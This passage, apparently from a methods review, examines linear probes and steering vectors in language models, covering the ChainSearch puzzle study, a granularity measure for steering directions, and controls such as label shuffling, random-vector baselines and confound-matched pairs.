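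The control doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the separation came entirely from format. The benchmark label is identical to the reasoning label, so removing the benchmark label amounts to subtracting the average activation for each kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have collapsed in the same way even if the model did represent deduction and induction separately. The paper concedes that this step may remove real signal, and leaves the more informative test of removing only option count and length for later. The experiment does show that this design can't distinguish reasoning from format, even when accuracy is 100%.

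The steering test is also inconclusive. The group added the mean difference between two kinds of reasoning on tasks that the model had got wrong, which corrected 40.0% of the answers. Twenty random vectors of the same length corrected 31.7% on average, and five of them did at least as well as the real vector, so $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. There were at most 15 tasks, so the 40% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The comparison gives no reason to think the real vector works better than a random one, but the test was also too small to detect a moderate effect.

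### A puzzle with checkable steps

In most reasoning tasks, nobody can tell whether a half-finished solution is still on track. To get around this, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri et al., 2026) introduces ChainSearch, a task that extends the numbers game Countdown. In Countdown, a player is given six numbers and combines them by arithmetic to reach a target, using each at most once. In ChainSearch, the solver writes down every move and the numbers left after it, and can write BACK to return to an earlier state. For example, it can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by calculating 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425.

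Every state has a label for whether the target is still reachable without going back. If only 3 and 10 are left, the possible results are 13, 7 and 30, so 425 is out of reach. Each complete attempt also has a label for whether its final expression is correct. The paper describes the reachability labels as exact, but its worked example wrongly gives 6 × 75 = 450 as a move that puts 425 out of reach. The target is still reachable, because 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 3 × 5 = 15, 15 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The mistake may be only in the example, but if the labels contain the same error, some states labelled unreachable are only ones that the reference solver abandoned.

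The group trained a three-million-parameter model, small enough to test every layer and component, on solutions from a search algorithm. The model solved 71% of new puzzles. Linear probes predicted the final outcome well above chance early in an attempt, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The rise also appeared in attempts with at most eight backtracks, so long, meandering attempts don't explain it. Puzzle difficulty might still explain the early predictions, because the group generated only one attempt per puzzle and couldn't compare attempts at the same puzzle.

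They then built three kinds of vector and steered with them. The last column gives results for 256 new puzzles, with the vector added at attention heads. For the mean difference and the optimised vector, the results come from the settings that fixed the most answers.

| Vector | How they built it | Stability across an attempt | Final answers fixed / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weights of a classifier for correctness | High at attention heads | 3 / 7 |
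| Mean difference | Average of correct minus average of incorrect | Highest | 5 / 4 |
| Direct optimisation | Trained to make a correct final expression more likely | Low | 5 / 3 |

None of the three reliably improved the model's reasoning. Steering at randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering at the heads where correct and incorrect attempts differed most. Reversing the sign of the mean difference had no consistent effect, whereas with a real correctness direction, one sign should help and the other should hurt. Adding vectors at more points in the attempt changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

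Steering may still have a small benefit. It fixed five answers and spoiled four, a net gain of one with a standard error of about three, so the result is compatible with a true gain of seven puzzles (3%). The choice of steering strength was also unreliable, because in the published comparison the group tried each strength on only 16 puzzles, of which the model would normally fail about five.

So ChainSearch yields directions that a probe can use to read correctness, but none that makes the model choose correct moves. One plausible reason is that the right move depends on the puzzle. A single vector can't make the model multiply 10 by 50 in one puzzle and 8 by 25 in another. Similarly, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that in larger models, vectors for individual questions worked but the average vector for a task didn't. The probe may be reading a by-product of the model's calculations that later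 layers don't use to choose a move.

### How far a direction turns between questions

Even a genuine concept may lack one direction that suits every input. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured this for 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of framing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions, and the group applied every pair to 100 questions. This gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine between differences from the same question, and $A$ the average over all pairs of differences. Their measure, granularity, is

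$$G=\frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = 0.5$, granularity is 1 and the direction is equally stable within and between questions. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = 0.25$, granularity is 2, because the five instruction pairs give similar directions on each question, but those directions change from one question to the next. The average direction then mixes these different directions. For many vectors of length 1, the typical cosine with their average direction is about $\sqrt{A}$, so at $A = 0.25$ the average direction is about 60 degrees from a typical difference.

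Across three models, concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower steering scores on held-out questions (a correlation of −0.46) and to need more trials to find a good layer and strength (0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in each. It also doesn't show whether a concept's direction really changes from question to question or stays the same while each question adds its own confound. A stable direction can still be wrong, because a consistent difference in answer format across all 500 pairs would also make them agree closely.

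Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied a lot between new inputs and was the opposite on many of them. Steering worked better when the differences between training pairs pointed in similar directions, which fits the results on granularity.

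### Which check catches which failure

With many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labelling of the pairs. Shuffling the labels detects a fit that arises only for this reason. The researcher swaps positive and negative at random, repeats the whole analysis and scores the result on new pairs. The repeat includes the choice of layer because if 41 layers each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The shuffle must also match how the pairs were made, so if many pairs reuse the same few solutions, the researcher must shuffle the labels of the solutions instead of the pairs. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, so this test can't detect confounds, which is why the probe for reasoning mode passed it so easily.

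Steering with random directions can reveal effects that any disturbance would produce, such as the corrected answers reported by Sahoo and colleagues. Twenty random vectors are too few, because even if the real vector has a larger effect than all of them, the $p$-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 199, it can fall to 0.005. The random vectors should have the same length as the real one and be added to the same layer. Vectors computed from shuffled labels are a stricter control, because they lie along directions in which the network's activations vary, while a random vector may point mostly along directions in which they vary little.

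A direction may predict well only because it tracks task difficulty or attempt length. To check for this, researchers can compare attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed, and keep only pairs of similar length. Matching in advance is safer than removing a confound afterwards by regression, which also removes the concept if the two always occur together. It also helps to report how well a trivial predictor does, such as one that uses only length or always gives the same answer. Poupart's probes on Leela Chess Zero looked weak but informative until they were compared with a rule that labels every line "preferred".

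Testing on held-out tasks reveals vectors that work only on the tasks they came from. A random split isn't enough if near-copies end up on both sides. In ChainSearch, for example, the inputs 1, 2, 6, 8, 25, 50 and 2, 3, 6, 8, 25, 50 have the same solution for a target of 202, 8 × 25 + 2. Nwadike and colleagues therefore kept all puzzles with the same target in one set. For software agents, this would mean holding out whole code bases. A study should also report the share of new inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, because the mean effect can look good even when that share is large.

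The most direct way to check for a particular confound is to compare pairs that differ only in that confound. Steering experiments need this comparison too. To test a "deduction" vector, a researcher could write the same logic problem with two answer options and with four. If real deductive and inductive tasks differ by 3 on the vector's scale and the two versions of one problem differ by 2.5, the vector mostly tracks format. For a vector from AlphaZero, the pairs could be lines of play that follow the same plan but have different evaluations.

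A confound can be easy to test for once someone has thought of it. In the Alice example, the test only requires changing one sentence to "Alice doesn't think it is positive", which makes her opinion negative but keeps the word "positive" available to repeat. The direction should reverse if it tracks her opinion and stay the same if it tracks repeated words.
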